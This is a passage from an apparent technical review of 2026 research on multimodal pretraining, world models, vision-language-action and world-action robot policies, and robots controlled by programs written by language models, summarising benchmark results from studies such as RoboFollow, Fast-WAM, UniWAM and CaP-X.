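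Most experts specialized in text, even though the training objective encouraged the router to use all experts evenly. Text experts dominated the early layers, while vision experts and mixed ones became more common in later layers. Describing an image and generating one used almost the same experts, with a correlation of at least 0.90 in every layer.

A single network can therefore develop largely separate machinery for words and images, which exchanges information through shared attention layers. Training separated these experts by kind of data, even though most had not been assigned to one. The network still counts as a merger, but its internal structure partly resembles composition. The routing counts show only where tokens go, not whether a mixed expert uses the same knowledge for a picture of a falling glass and a sentence about one.

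### Uneven transfer between tasks

The Meta and Oxford study, *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*, separated understanding images from generating them. The network learned to understand images by writing captions for them, and it generated images from text. The experiments held one type of training data at 50 billion tokens and added up to 200 billion tokens of another.

| Added training | Effect on text | Effect on image understanding | Effect on image generation |
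|---|---|---|---|
| Text | not applicable | better | better |
| Image understanding | slightly worse | not applicable | better |
| Image generation | neutral | neutral | not applicable |

The last row matters most for world models, because a video world model learns by generating frames. Learning to generate images neither damaged nor improved the network's language performance, and the result was the same with three other ways of turning images into tokens. The study used mostly still images, so it doesn't establish whether learning to predict motion would transfer better.

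Average scores can hide some transfer. In an experiment with computer-drawn scenes of simple objects, the study removed one concept, such as the colour yellow, from one kind of visual training (generating scenes or answering questions about them) and left it in the other. Networks that had seen yellow objects only in generation training could not answer questions about them. After a little training on such questions, though, they learned the concept much faster than networks that had never seen it, because generation had taught them something about colours and shapes that they couldn't yet connect to words.

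The study also found that adding video made text prediction slightly worse, whereas Tong and colleagues had found a slight improvement. The networks trained on 50 billion tokens of text and 50 billion of images, and the study varied how complicated the images were. Compared with text alone, real video raised text perplexity by 0.052 and photographs by 0.075. Both effects are very small, since perplexity was around 16 in many of the study's longer runs. Every run used the same random seed, so the study doesn't measure how much the results vary by chance.

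Surprisingly, even the simplest images lowered text perplexity, by 0.211 for a single plain colour and by 0.183 for random noise. An image of one colour contains no information about how the world works. If such images can improve text prediction more than real video does, a small drop in perplexity after training on video is not evidence that the network has learned physics from it.

In the same experiment, text and images both did best when they shared attention layers but had separate feed-forward layers. When they shared all the layers, both did worse than in separate networks. Separating the attention layers as well as the feed-forward layers removed most of the benefit, and separating everything removed all of it. These tests used only the simplest text and images, where the effects are largest, but the results agree with the design that Tong and colleagues chose for real data.

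### Adding vision late

Joint training from the start is expensive, so a developer may prefer to train on text first and add images later. In the first experiment on this in *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*, every network received a trillion tokens in total, but some trained on up to 800 billion tokens of text before seeing any images. The longer images were delayed, the worse the network did on almost all visual tests, while its advantage in text levelled off.

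That test does not separate the effect of introducing images late from the effect of training on fewer of them. Images made up half of the data once they were introduced, so a network that started on them after 800 billion tokens saw only 100 billion tokens of images, compared with 500 billion for a network that had them from the start. A larger comparison, using networks with 13.5 billion parameters trained on two trillion tokens, kept the amount of visual data equal by packing the late network's share into the last 40% of training. The early network still scored about a point higher, with 41.4% compared with 40.7% on questions about images, and 52.9% compared with 51.8% on text benchmarks.

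The study then looked for the cause inside the networks. It trained versions that had received different amounts of text-only training on the same additional 200 billion tokens, half of them visual. In the versions with more text-only training, the activations in the layers reserved for images were smaller, and the network directed less attention to the image when it answered a question or generated a picture. It relied more on what it had learned from text. The study calls this pattern "vision laziness".

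The effect may explain some failures of multimodal language models on physical questions, since many of these models, and the VLAs built on them, learned text first. But training order can't explain all the failures, because misreading the pictures was not the main problem on DominoBench.

The study tried all six orders of training on text, image understanding and image generation, and none matched joint training on the visual tests. Those orders included training on images before text, which LeCun's comparison with a four-year-old might suggest, since infants see for months before they speak.

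### Whether video can improve reasoning in text

Developers have a practical reason to hope that video can help train language models, because good text is running out. In *Mid-Training Language Models on Raw Video*, Hwang, Shen and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that the world's video amounts to 1,350 trillion text tokens, about 2.6 times the indexed web. They took an existing language model, Qwen3-1.7B, and trained it on seven million uncaptioned video clips to predict the latents of the next patch of video. They then gave this version and the original the same training on images and instructions.

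The version trained on video scored 5.1 points higher on image benchmarks and 2.9 points higher on video benchmarks. It averaged 48.9 on 14 text benchmarks, compared with 48.0 for the other version. Both versions were worse at mathematics than the original Qwen3. Training on images and instructions lowered the score on school mathematics problems by 23.5 points without the video stage and by 18.6 points with it. The video stage had apparently prepared the model for images, so later training did less damage, but it had not improved the model's reasoning beyond that of the original Qwen3.

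Joint training does seem to have a narrower benefit. *More Than Seeing* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a cleaner test by the team that estimated how much computation joint training requires. The team trained pairs of networks from scratch on identical text and captions, but replaced every image with blank padding for one network in each pair. Any difference between the two must therefore come from the content of the images.

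Training with images made almost no difference to the prediction of ordinary text or to the average score on 15 language benchmarks, including coding and mathematics. But on spatial problems described entirely in words, the largest network scored 44.3% when trained with images and 39.9% when trained without them. The most consistent gains were in locating objects, following routes and planning how to stack blocks. When asked for complete block-stacking plans, it solved 27.6% of problems, compared with 21.0% for the network trained with padding in place of images. On questions about physical common sense, the average benefit over the course of training was small.

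The gain was about 3.6 points for a network that uses 128 million parameters per token but only about 1.2 points for two larger ones, so it can't be reliably extrapolated to frontier models. The networks saw images but were trained to predict only text, so the result supports multimodal input more than it supports adding a world model's objective.

Perplexity, the measure that Tong and colleagues used, could easily fail to show a benefit like this. Suppose that 1% of the tokens in ordinary text depend on understanding space or motion, and that video training reduces −log p on those tokens by 0.5, a large improvement. The average over all tokens falls by only 0.005, which lowers a perplexity of 13.3 to 13.23. Damage to a rare skill could be just as hard to detect.

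Visual data can improve a model's language ability more broadly when it contains text. *Scalable Visual Pretraining for Language Intelligence* (2026) reports that training on images of document pages consistently beats training on the text extracted from the same documents. The page images keep the figures, equations and layout that extraction loses. This method is a better way of reading documents, but its success is not evidence that footage of kitchens and streets will make a model better at writing programs.

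For now, developers of world models have more reason to train on both text and video than developers of language models for code. Adding text to a world model improves image generation and lets the model accept instructions in words, while adding video to a code model brings little benefit and makes training more expensive. One model can do both jobs with a modest loss in text performance, at least at the sizes tested so far.

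### Small networks and large expectations

The networks in all these studies are small. They use at most a few billion parameters per token, and the largest that Tong and colleagues describe have about 50 billion in total. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* raises the possibility that a much larger network could reason better by using image generation as an internal simulator, but no experiment has tested this.

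The tests of language are also simple. Tong and colleagues measured text ability by perplexity, and the Meta and Oxford study added short questions about common sense and general knowledge. Neither study tested coding or long chains of reasoning, or included the later training on tasks with checkable answers that gives current language models much of their skill at both. The slight losses on unfamiliar text call for caution because hard programming tasks are often unlike anything in the training data.

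*Beyond Language Modeling* predicts that the boundary between multimodal models and world models "will blur" as networks and datasets grow. LeCun is one of its senior authors, although its network learns by generating images, which fits poorly with his preference for JEPA. The prediction has also had only limited testing on physical tasks, since Tong and colleagues scored the network's navigation plans against recorded paths and never had it drive a robot.

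## Robot experiments comparing language-based and video-based policies

Tong and colleagues did not test their navigation plans physically, but researchers can test policies on a robot arm. When the arm pushes a real glass, a small error in direction or force changes what happens next, and the policy controlling the arm has to respond to the result. Vision-language-action models (VLAs) are built on a multimodal language model, while world-action models (WAMs) are usually built on a video generator. Both output movements directly, unlike a language model that writes a program for the robot to run.

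If the division-of-labour claim is right, policies that predict future states should do better, especially in unfamiliar conditions.

### How a VLA and a WAM produce an action

Suppose the instruction is "slide the glass to the edge". A typical current VLA works like this:

1. An encoder turns the camera images into visual tokens, and the instruction becomes language tokens.
2. The multimodal language model processes all the tokens together, which lets it connect the word "glass" to the right part of the image.
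3. A smaller network, the action expert, starts with random numbers in place of a short sequence of movements. It reads the language model's activations and uses flow matching to turn the noise into real movements over a few steps.
4. The robot carries out the movements, takes new images and starts again.

Most policies predict a chunk of several movements at once. *World Model for Robot Learning* explains that chunks keep the motion coherent and reduce compounding errors.

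A WAM that generates the future adds a stage before the movements:

1. An encoder compresses the current image into latents, and a text encoder processes the instruction.
2. The video generator starts with noise in place of the future frames and refines it into a short forecast of the task being done.
3. An action expert reads the forecast and infers which movements would produce it. In some WAMs, the video and the movements emerge from the noise together.
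4. The robot carries out the movements, takes new images and starts again.

Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-WAM*, write this procedure as an integral over possible future videos v, where o is the current observation and ℓ is the instruction:

p(a | o, ℓ) = ∫ p(v | o, ℓ) p(a | o, ℓ, v) dv

In principle, the policy weighs every future by its probability. In practice, it samples one.

The two kinds of policy learn different things from pretraining. A multimodal language model has learned from images paired with text, so a VLA may recognise a gravy boat that appears in none of its robot recordings. But still images don't show how a gravy boat tips when a gripper catches its handle. A video generator has learned from a great deal of motion and contact, but its link to language comes mostly from captions. *UniWAM* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this trade-off and argues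 that WAMs are weaker at understanding unfamiliar scenes and reasoning about complex tasks. Demonstrations, usually recordings of a person steering the robot, have to supply whatever pretraining left out.

### Four ways to add prediction to one VLA

Comparing a finished VLA with a finished WAM reveals little about the effect of prediction, because the two usually also differ in size, pretraining and robot data. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* by adding future prediction to a single VLA in four ways. Every version used the same multimodal language model (Qwen3-VL-2B), demonstrations and training schedule as a baseline that predicted only actions.

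For the training target, a fixed image encoder called DINOv3 turned frames from 4, 8, 12 and 16 steps ahead into latents z. The policy produced its own forecast ẑ, and training minimised

loss = action loss + 0.1 × (1 − cos(ẑ, z))

The cosine is 1 when the forecast and the real latents point in the same direction. As in a JEPA, the policy predicts latents and never has to draw a frame. The four designs differ in which part of the network makes the forecast:

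- **Alignment:** The language model's own visual tokens have to contain the forecast, and a small add-on network reads it from them during training. The deployed policy omits the add-on, so it is the same size as the baseline.
- **Query tokens:** Sixteen extra tokens in the language model's input gather information about the future, and the action expert reads them.
- **Separate stream:** A second, smaller transformer runs beside the language model, reads from it at every layer and gradually refines a forecast. The action expert reads both networks at every layer.
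- **External predictor:** A standalone transformer produces a finished forecast, which the action expert reads along with the language model's tokens.

Ma and colleagues trained each version on 50 demonstrations per task and ran 40 trials per task on a real arm. Two of the four tasks were dynamic, meaning objects moved while the robot worked.

| Design | Cover a block with a box | Put corn on a rack | Pick up a tomato (dynamic) | Put a tomato on a plate (dynamic) | Average |
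|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 62.5% | 60.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 45.0% |
| Query tokens | 67.5% | 65.0% | 57.5% | 35.0% | 56.3% |
| Alignment | 77.5% | 85.0% | 47.5% | 25.0% | 58.8% |
| External predictor | 90.0% | 67.5% | 70.0% | 42.5% | 67.5% |
| Separate stream | 87.5% | 77.5% | 75.0% | 55.0% | 73.8% |

All four designs beat the baseline on every task. Each average comes from 160 trials, so its margin of error is about seven or eight points. The separate stream's lead of nearly 29 points over the baseline is much too large to be chance, but the 11-point gain from query tokens is borderline. The trials also can't establish that the separate stream is better than the external predictor.

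In simulation, the benefit was larger on long tasks. Ma and colleagues used RoboTwin 2.0, a simulator of two-armed robots, and first tested the policies in scenes like those in the demonstrations. The four designs gained 5.5 to 8.6 points over the baseline on short tasks and 16.5 to 26.3 points on long ones, where the baseline succeeded only 30.7% of the time. The gains may be smaller on short tasks because those tasks can require little more than reacting to what the camera currently shows.

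Most of this benefit disappeared when the simulator varied the clutter, lighting, textures and table height. The baseline then succeeded in 12.7% of trials, and the four designs in 11.8% to 14.8%. This is the opposite of what the division-of-labour claim predicts. Results fit the claim better on LIBERO-Plus, a benchmark that changes seven aspects of the simulated LIBERO tasks, including camera position and instruction wording. The designs gained 1.1 to 4.4 points on it, compared with 0.9 to 1.9 on the original tasks. However, the baseline had already reached 96.7% on the original tasks, which left little room for improvement.

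To test whether the gains on LIBERO-Plus came from the extra network or from its forecasts, Ma and colleagues removed the prediction objective from the separate-stream design but kept the stream. This version scored 73.6%, compared with 71.8% for the baseline and 76.2% for the full version. When the stream had to reproduce the latents of the current frame instead of future ones, the score was 74.0%. About half of the improvement over the baseline therefore came from predicting the future.

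The choice of latents mattered too. With latents from V-JEPA 2.1, the newer version of Meta's video model, the separate stream averaged 77.6% on LIBERO-Plus over three training runs, compared with 76.4% with DINOv3. Latents from a video generator's encoder, which preserve more visual detail, did worse. This gives some support to LeCun's view that a predictor should leave out unnecessary detail. But the external predictor scored slightly below the action-only baseline with V-JEPA latents, so the best target depends on the rest of the design.

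### Why a separate stream worked best

The separate stream had the highest average on the real robot, on LIBERO-Plus and in a simulated benchmark with moving objects, where it succeeded 15.5% of the time, compared with 10.6% for the baseline. But query tokens did best in familiar RoboTwin scenes, and the external predictor did best on LIBERO when the policies had only a quarter of the demonstrations.

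The most likely reason for its overall lead is that prediction had its own weights. In the alignment and query-token designs, the language model uses the same weights to represent the instruction and forecast the scene, and its grasp of language seems to suffer. On LIBERO-Plus tasks with reworded instructions, alignment scored 1.9 points below the baseline and query tokens scored 2.9 points below. The separate stream and the external predictor were each within 0.2 points of the baseline.

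Stronger evidence comes from π0.5, a VLA that the company Physical Intelligence had already trained on large amounts of robot data. Adding the alignment design reduced its success in familiar RoboTwin scenes from 69.1% to 63.6%, and in varied scenes from 46.4% to 41.0%. The damage also grew with the weight of the prediction objective:

| Weight of the prediction objective | Success in familiar scenes | Change from π0.5 alone |
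|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 67.8% | −1.3 points |
| 0.05 | 65.4% | −3.7 points |
| 0.10 | 63.6% | −5.5 points |
| 0.20 | 60.2% | −8.9 points |

The separate stream instead improved π0.5 modestly, by 2.2 points in familiar scenes and 3.3 in varied ones. On long tasks in familiar scenes, where the weaker policy had benefited greatly, π0.5 improved by only 0.4 points. π0.5 may have already learned from its robot data much of what the weaker policy gained from the forecasts, although Ma and colleagues caution that the two policies also differ in other ways.

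These results are evidence against using the same weights for both jobs, but not against training the two abilities together. The separate stream and the language model were trained jointly and exchanged information at every layer. The whole policy counts as one network under the rule Kadam and Parsa applied to π₀, but it has some separate weights for each job, as do the best of the networks trained from scratch on text and images.

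The policy is still far from a merger in the strong sense. Ma and colleagues measured success at robot tasks, so their results don't show whether the language model could still write or how accurate the forecasts were. The forecasts also don't depend on which action the robot chooses, because the stream that produces them has no access to the action tokens. It predicts how the scene will look if the task goes as it did in the demonstrations, so it can't compare the effects of a two-centimetre push and a ten-centimetre one, as a model of p(s′ | s, a) could.

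The separate stream also made the policy take longer to choose its movements, 136 milliseconds instead of 103, while alignment added no time.

### Direct comparisons between VLAs and WAMs

Policies built on video generators are harder to compare with VLAs on equal terms. *RoboSeed* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) scored 12 trained policies from two families of each kind on capability, the resources needed for training and deployment, and the quality of the evidence for them. It gives no overall ranking because the test procedures differed and some measurements were missing. One of the WAMs, LiLa-WAM, takes a visual description of its task instead of instructions in words. All the paper's new results on success came from simulation.

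Chen and colleagues list published RoboTwin scores for policies trained only on tidy scenes. The eight VLAs average about 63% in tidy scenes and 30% in varied ones. The five WAMs, excluding Chen and colleagues' own model, average about 75% and 24%. The WAMs did better in familiar conditions and lost more when conditions changed, which is again the reverse of the division-of-labour prediction. But scores vary widely within each group, ranging in varied scenes from 10.6% to 67.9% for the VLAs and from 1.2% to 48.7% for the WAMs. The policies also differed in pretraining and in the amount of robot data they used, so the averages are weak evidence about the two approaches.

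Different papers can report different scores for the same policy. OpenVLA-OFT, a widely used VLA, scores 69.6% on LIBERO-Plus in Ma and colleagues' comparison and 79.5% in Chen and colleagues'. The difference may come from training data or test settings, and it is bigger than most improvements reported on this benchmark. The original LIBERO tasks are no better for ranking policies, because 14 recent VLAs and WAMs all score between 94.4% and 99.2%. The top two are half a point apart, which is about ten of the usual 2,000 trials.

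Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RoboFollow*, made a fairer comparison. They fine-tuned seven VLAs and two WAMs on the same 3,750 simulated demonstrations and tested whether the policies followed instructions. In many benchmarks, a scene allows only one sensible task, so a policy can succeed without using the instruction at all. RoboFollow's scenes allow up to 16 tasks each. Guo and colleagues measure this ambiguity as the entropy of the task T given the scene S:

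H(T | S) = −Σ p(s) Σ p(t | s) log₂ p(t | s)

Once the scene is known, the remaining uncertainty about the task is 3.8 bits for RoboFollow, equivalent to a choice among about 14 equally likely tasks, and 0.9 bits for LIBERO.

The benchmark then changes the layout, the instruction or both. Its intent score credits the robot for choosing the right object, place or order of steps, even if it fumbles the movement. The middle columns below show results from scenes that test spatial relations, for example by asking the robot to pick up the object to the left of another.

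| Policy | Kind | Spatial relations, as in training | Same instructions, objects swapped | Average over all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | VLA | 99.1% | 45.5% | 55.7% |
| ACoT-VLA | VLA | 100.0% | 8.7% | 53.5% |
| π₀ | VLA | 98.2% | 0.0% | 48.4% |
| Fast-WAM | WAM | 83.1% | 0.0% | 39.3% |
| Motus | WAM | 73.4% | 11.3% | 36.8% |
| LingBot-VLA | VLA | 80.9% | 0.0% | 35.2% |
| X-VLA | VLA | 76.7% | 0.0% | 34.3% |
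| GR00T N1.6 | VLA | 71.4% | 0.0% | 32.7% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | VLA | 9.8% | 0.0% | 10.7% |

The two WAMs ranked behind three VLAs and ahead of four. The best VLAs followed instructions better than either WAM, as expected from their pretraining, but most VLAs did not. Six of the nine policies scored zero after the objects swapped places, probably because they had learned to associate each instruction with a location.

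These failures also show that a policy can inherit an understanding of language without using it. Guo and colleagues asked the multimodal language models 20 questions about one set of scenes. The model inside the fine-tuned π0.5 answered three correctly, while the newer Qwen3-VL-4B answered 19. Yet a policy they built on Qwen3-VL-4B scored only 6.3% for intent when the objects in those scenes changed places. Fine-tuning had not taught the action expert to use the language model's ability to describe the scene.

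Most of RoboFollow's tests are in simulation with simple objects. A small trial on a real robot included only π0.5, which succeeded in 20 of 40 attempts with instructions from its training and 6 of 40 with new ones. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of demonstrations may have damaged the policies' earlier abilities. Guo and colleagues note that π0.7, a successor to π0.5, reportedly follows instructions better after training on more varied data.

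Chen and colleagues ran one of the few comparisons of a VLA and a WAM on a real robot. They trained π0.5 (the VLA) and Motus (the WAM) on 200 demonstrations of each task. When the robot was told to "Tidy up the desk", a job with six stages, π0.5 completed 4.8 stages on average and Motus completed 3.2. This result covers a single task, and π0.5's lead may come from its earlier robot training rather than its language model.

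### Whether a WAM needs to generate the future

Generating video is slow, and a robot has to wait for the forecast before it can act. Yuan and colleagues suspected that video forecasting helps mainly during training. Their policy, Fast-WAM, learns both to generate future video and to choose actions, but the component that chooses actions, called the action expert, never receives the future frames. They could therefore switch off video generation after training. The video network then processes the current image once and passes its activations to the action expert.

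They compared Fast-WAM with three variants built on the same video generator, Wan2.2-5B:

| Variant | Learns to predict video | Generates the future while acting | RoboTwin success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM | yes | no | 91.8% |
| Video and actions generated together | yes | yes | 90.6% |
| Video first, then actions | yes | yes | 91.3% |
| No video training on robot data | no | no | 83.8% |

Fast-WAM, a world action model (WAM), learns to predict video during training but chooses actions without generating forecasts at run time. Skipping the forecasts did not hurt performance, but removing video prediction from training lowered it by eight points. Fast-WAM chose its actions in 190 milliseconds, more than four times faster than existing WAMs that generate future video. Yuan and colleagues concluded that the main value of video prediction may lie in the representations the model learns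 from it during training.

That conclusion holds only for conditions like those in training. Half of the RoboTwin tests used varied scenes, but 25,000 of the 27,500 training demonstrations did too. Chen and colleagues list results for policies trained only on tidy scenes, and among these Fast-WAM succeeds in 1.2% of trials in varied scenes.

In *iWAM*, Kapoor, Sobol Mark and colleagues (2026) compared Fast-WAM with a policy that generates video first. They trained both on DROID, a large and varied collection of real robot recordings, then tested them on new tasks in new surroundings. Both policies used Wan2.2-5B and an action expert of the same size.

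| Test | Fast-WAM | Video first, then actions |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated new tasks | 9.2% | 96.7% |
| Real new tasks (60 trials each) | 13.3% | 80.0% |
| LIBERO, as in training | 97.6% | 98.5% |
| LIBERO with altered objects, positions or instructions | 51.3% | 54.4% |

On a real task with three blocks, Fast-WAM put at least one block in the bowl in 80% of trials but never all three. It sometimes picked up objects unrelated to the instruction. The video generator could still produce plausible forecasts of these unfamiliar scenes, so the network contained the knowledge, but Fast-WAM's action expert did not use it well.

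The large gap on DROID calls for some caution, because Kapoor and colleagues were developing a rival to Fast-WAM, and on altered LIBERO tasks the difference was only three points in this comparison and seven when the video and action networks trained together. Their tests are still better evidence about unfamiliar conditions than those of Yuan and colleagues. Results from the four ways of adding prediction to a VLA agree with theirs. The alignment design, which makes no forecast at run time, succeeded in 81.3% of trials with stationary objects, close to the separate stream's 82.5%. With moving objects, it succeeded in 36.3% of trials, compared with 65.0% for the separate stream.

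A policy may need only a rough idea of the future, however. If a robot can go around a glass on either side, the current image doesn't determine which way it will go, and an action expert that reads only that image may blend the two paths. Even a blurry forecast resolves this ambiguity. Kapoor and colleagues' policy, iWAM, uses this idea. In flow matching, each starting noise leads to one particular future, so the noise is enough to identify that future. During training, iWAM runs the process backwards from the real future to find the noise that would produce it, passes that noise through the video network once and trains the action expert on the resulting activations. While acting, it picks random noise and again needs only one pass. It nearly matched the success rate of the policy that generates full video, with about one-sixth of the delay.

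*Latent Action as Intention Enables Efficient Future Imagination for World Action Models (2026)* describes another compromise, in which the policy predicts a short sequence of latent actions as a plan instead of generating video. In both designs, the action expert still receives information about a specific future, without the computation needed to render it.

### Whether predicting and acting help each other

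Most WAMs forecast a successful future without being given the robot's actions, so they don't learn p(s′ | s, a) directly. In *Can World and Action Modeling Benefit Each Other under Unified Causal Training?*, Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained OneWM to be both a world model and a policy. In some training examples, it receives the real actions and predicts the video that follows. In others, it generates the actions from noise. In a third group, it receives the first few actions and generates the rest.

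Learning the effects of actions made OneWM a better policy. On LIBERO-Plus, it succeeded in 59.3% of trials, while two WAMs with the same architecture and ordinary video training reached 53.4% and 52.5%. In RoboCasa365, a simulator of household tasks in which the robot often has to move around, OneWM scored 36.7% and the only matched WAM that Su and colleagues tested scored 28.3%. OneWM also beat that WAM on three real-world tasks.

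The benefit to video prediction was smaller. OneWM's forecasts were closer to the real video on all three simulated benchmarks than those of an identical network that learned only to predict video from actions. They improved by about half a decibel, which is an 11% to 13% reduction in squared pixel error. On LIBERO, however, OneWM was slightly worse on one measure of realism. Nvidia's report on Cosmos 3 had found that adding action prediction slightly reduced the quality of generated video, so the benefit probably depends on the architecture and training.

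OneWM's success at controlling robots depends on its mix of training examples. In standard training, the model generated all the actions in 60% of examples and received all of them in 15%. When Su and colleagues changed these shares to 30% and 25%, success on LIBERO-Plus fell from 59.3% to 38.0%, while the quality of the video predictions barely changed. A policy has to generate its own actions when it controls a robot, and fewer examples in the altered mix trained it to do that.

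OneWM is good evidence that a single model can be trained both to act and to predict the effects of actions, and that each task helps the other. Because it receives instructions through a text encoder and never learns to produce text, it doesn't provide evidence about language models.

### Combining both kinds of pretraining

Chen and colleagues' UniWAM combines Qwen3-VL-2B, the multimodal language model in Ma and colleagues' experiments, with Wan2.2-5B, the video generator in Fast-WAM, and adds an action expert. Each part keeps its own weights, but all three share information through attention at every layer. The action expert can therefore use the language model's representation of the instruction and the video generator's forecast as it develops.

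Each kind of training data goes to the parts that can use it. About 8.3 million questions and answers about images and video train only the language model. Around 5,000 hours of video recorded by people wearing cameras train the language model and the video generator, but not the action expert, because the recorded hand movements are imprecise. Another 5,000 hours of robot recordings train all three.

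Chen and colleagues address two problems in training that other policies had. They turn the robot's movements into sentences and train the language model to predict the sentences. This is meant to protect the model's abilities, since it learns about movement as text instead of fitting forecasts into its visual tokens. They also add extra noise to the future frames in half of the examples during the last stage of training, so that the action expert doesn't learn to rely on perfect forecasts.

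On four real-robot tasks that tested instruction following, UniWAM chose the right object and action in 82.5% of trials and completed the task in 67.5%. π0.5, trained on the same demonstrations of these tasks, reached about 61% and 54%. UniWAM's advantage was smaller in the desk-tidying test, where it completed 5.0 of the six stages and π0.5 completed 4.8. In simulation, UniWAM's score fell only from 75.1% in tidy RoboTwin scenes to 68.3% in varied ones. GigaBrain-0.7, a VLA in Chen and colleagues' list, was just as steady at 66.8% and 67.9%, so a policy can be robust without a video generator.

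Much of UniWAM's success comes from its robot data. In Chen and colleagues' tests, pretraining on robot recordings alone raised average RoboTwin success from 46.2% to 67.5%. Human video added about four points, and the millions of questions and answers added less than half a point. Without any of this pretraining, the best version of the combined architecture averaged 51.7%, below π0.5's 58.4%. Training the language model on sentences about movement raised success by about five points. But every version included the video generator, so the tests don't measure how much its forecasts contributed.

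## Robots controlled by programs that language models write

VLAs and WAMs both learn their movements from recordings, mostly of robots. A language model that is good at programming may not need any recordings, because it can write a program that finds the glass, works out where to push it and moves the arm, much as a robotics engineer would. Researchers call this method code-as-policy. It is the clearest test of whether language models can replace world models, because the language model writes code to do a job that belongs to world models under the division-of-labour claim.

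### From an instruction to a moving arm

The language model works with a library of existing routines. Suppose the instruction is again to slide the glass to the edge of the table:

1. The model reads the instruction and the documentation for the routines.
2. It writes a program. One routine outlines the glass in the camera image and uses a depth camera to locate it. The program then calculates a point just behind the glass and the distance to the edge. Other routines convert that point into joint angles and plan a path for the arm that avoids collisions. If the task involves picking something up, a grasping routine proposes where to grip it.
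3. The computer runs the program, and the arm moves.
4. The model reads the program's output, including any error messages and the glass's new position.
5. If the glass has stopped short, the model writes another program that continues from there.

In this loop, the motion planner calculates where the arm will go, and the program then pushes, measures and corrects. No part of it predicts how the glass will respond, so code-as-policy in its simplest form has no world model in the functional sense. It still usually relies on other neural networks, trained on data, to recognise objects and propose grasps.

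### Taking away the human-made routines

Early versions of the method relied on powerful routines, such as a single command that stacks a list of objects in order, so it was unclear how much the language model contributed. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *CaP-X* by having 12 models, including Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, write programs for seven simulated tasks, such as stacking cubes, wiping up a spill and passing an object between two arms.

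In the easiest setting, the models had high-level routines and the exact position of every object. Fu and colleagues then made the models rely on camera images, replaced the high-level routines with the low-level ones they were built from, and finally removed the examples of how to use the low-level routines. Average success fell at each step, and program crashes explain only part of the decline. *SimEX* (2026), from a team at Amazon, similarly notes that the method often depends on carefully designed routines that the user must supply.

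For comparison, seven of the paper's authors wrote and debugged programs with the same routines, and these programs succeeded 88.5% of the time on average. No model matched this in the hardest setting, but the models had only one attempt, without debugging.

Feedback made up for much of the loss. Most models improved when they could read their program's output and try again. Adding raw camera images made the results worse, but adding a second model's written description of what had changed in the scene made them better. With low-level routines and this kind of feedback, Gemini 3 Pro did better than it had in a single attempt with high-level routines.

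Fu and colleagues built these lessons into an agent called CaP-Agent0, which also combines several draft programs and uses nine helper functions taken from earlier successful programs. The agent matched or beat the human-written programs on four of the seven tasks. The comparison somewhat favours the agent, because it could revise its code during a trial and its helper functions came from programs for the same seven tasks.

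Being able to revise also helped in a simulated household, where CaP-Agent0 picked up a radio in 56% of 25 trials, compared with 36% for a human-written program. This was partly because CaP-Agent0 moved the robot to get a better view when it lost sight of the radio.

### Comparisons with VLAs

LIBERO-PRO is a version of the LIBERO tasks that swaps objects' positions or changes the instruction so that the robot has to handle a different object. Fu and colleagues compared CaP-Agent0 with three VLAs on 30 LIBERO-PRO tasks. OpenVLA and π0 scored zero on every task, so the table shows only π0.5.

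| Group of tasks | Change | π0.5 | CaP-Agent0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | Positions swapped | 17% | 22% |
| Objects | New instruction | 1% | 18% |
| Goals | Positions swapped | 38% | 26% |
| Goals | New instruction | 0% | 17% |
| Spatial relations | Positions swapped | 20% | 12% |
| Spatial relations | New instruction | 1% | 14% |

The agent's clear advantage was in following new instructions. π0.5 almost always failed at this, as most VLAs did in RoboFollow when objects changed places. The agent had no training on these tasks, whereas the VLAs had learned from LIBERO demonstrations, but its scores were far too low for practical use.

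Later agents did much better. *World Action Agent* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports 72.0% on LIBERO-PRO for ASPIRE, an agent that diagnoses and repairs its programs and keeps a library of skills. The paper's own system reached 75.6% without writing programs. A multimodal language model proposes a position for the gripper. The system then draws a translucent robot there in each camera view and checks whether the arm can reach it, and the model revises the proposal before anything moves. The preview covers the arm's movement but not how the objects will react, so this system also doesn't use a learned world model.

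None of these results compares a program with a WAM on the same robot and tasks, so they don't show which approach is better.

### Reinforcement learning and real robots

A small language model can learn to write better robot programs by trial and error. Fu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, for 50 rounds on each of three tasks. The model wrote programs, a simulator ran them, and the model earned a reward for each program that completed the task.

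| Task | Before training | After training | Human-written program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube, simulated | 25% | 80% | 93% |
| Stack cubes, simulated | 4% | 44% | 73% |
| Wipe a spill, simulated | 30% | 93% | 100% |
| Lift a cube, real | 24% | 84% | 92% |
| Stack cubes, real | 12% | 76% | 84% |

The skill transferred from simulation to a real arm because the programs call the same routines in both. The perception routine handles the differences between simulated and real images, which a network that turns images directly into movements would have to handle itself. The real-arm results come from only 25 trials per task. Stacking may have been easier on the real arm, since the human-written program also did better there.

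### Rehearsal in a physics engine

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, and his colleagues have developed Graph-as-Policy, a more structured version of the method (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026, *GaP*). It is designed for jobs such as packing groceries, in which the robot and workspace stay the same but the objects and their positions vary. One agent divides the job into parts, and others build each part from a library of 51 skills. The result is a graph whose nodes are operations, such as locating a pan or planning a grasp, and whose connections determine what data each node receives and what runs next.

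The agents can then test the graph in a physics engine, software that calculates motion from equations for forces, friction and contact. They examine each failure, change the responsible part of the graph and test it again. They also try each change on 100 new arrangements of the objects, and reject it if it lowers the success rate or slows the robot down. The graph runs on the robot without the agents or the physics engine.

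For example, to make popcorn, the robot has to turn on a stove, put a pan on it, remove the pan and turn the stove off. The first graph succeeded in 33% of simulated trials. The simulator's output showed that the gripper wasn't touching the pan, so the agents changed the grasping method. They then set the perception routine to detect the handle and adjusted where the pan should go on the burner. Success rose to 94% in simulation, and the final graph worked in 18 of 20 trials on a real robot.

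On simulated grocery tasks, the graphs also beat two VLAs. The first two columns of results give the share of trials in which the robot put the requested item in a basket. The last column gives the share of six items that the robot packed.

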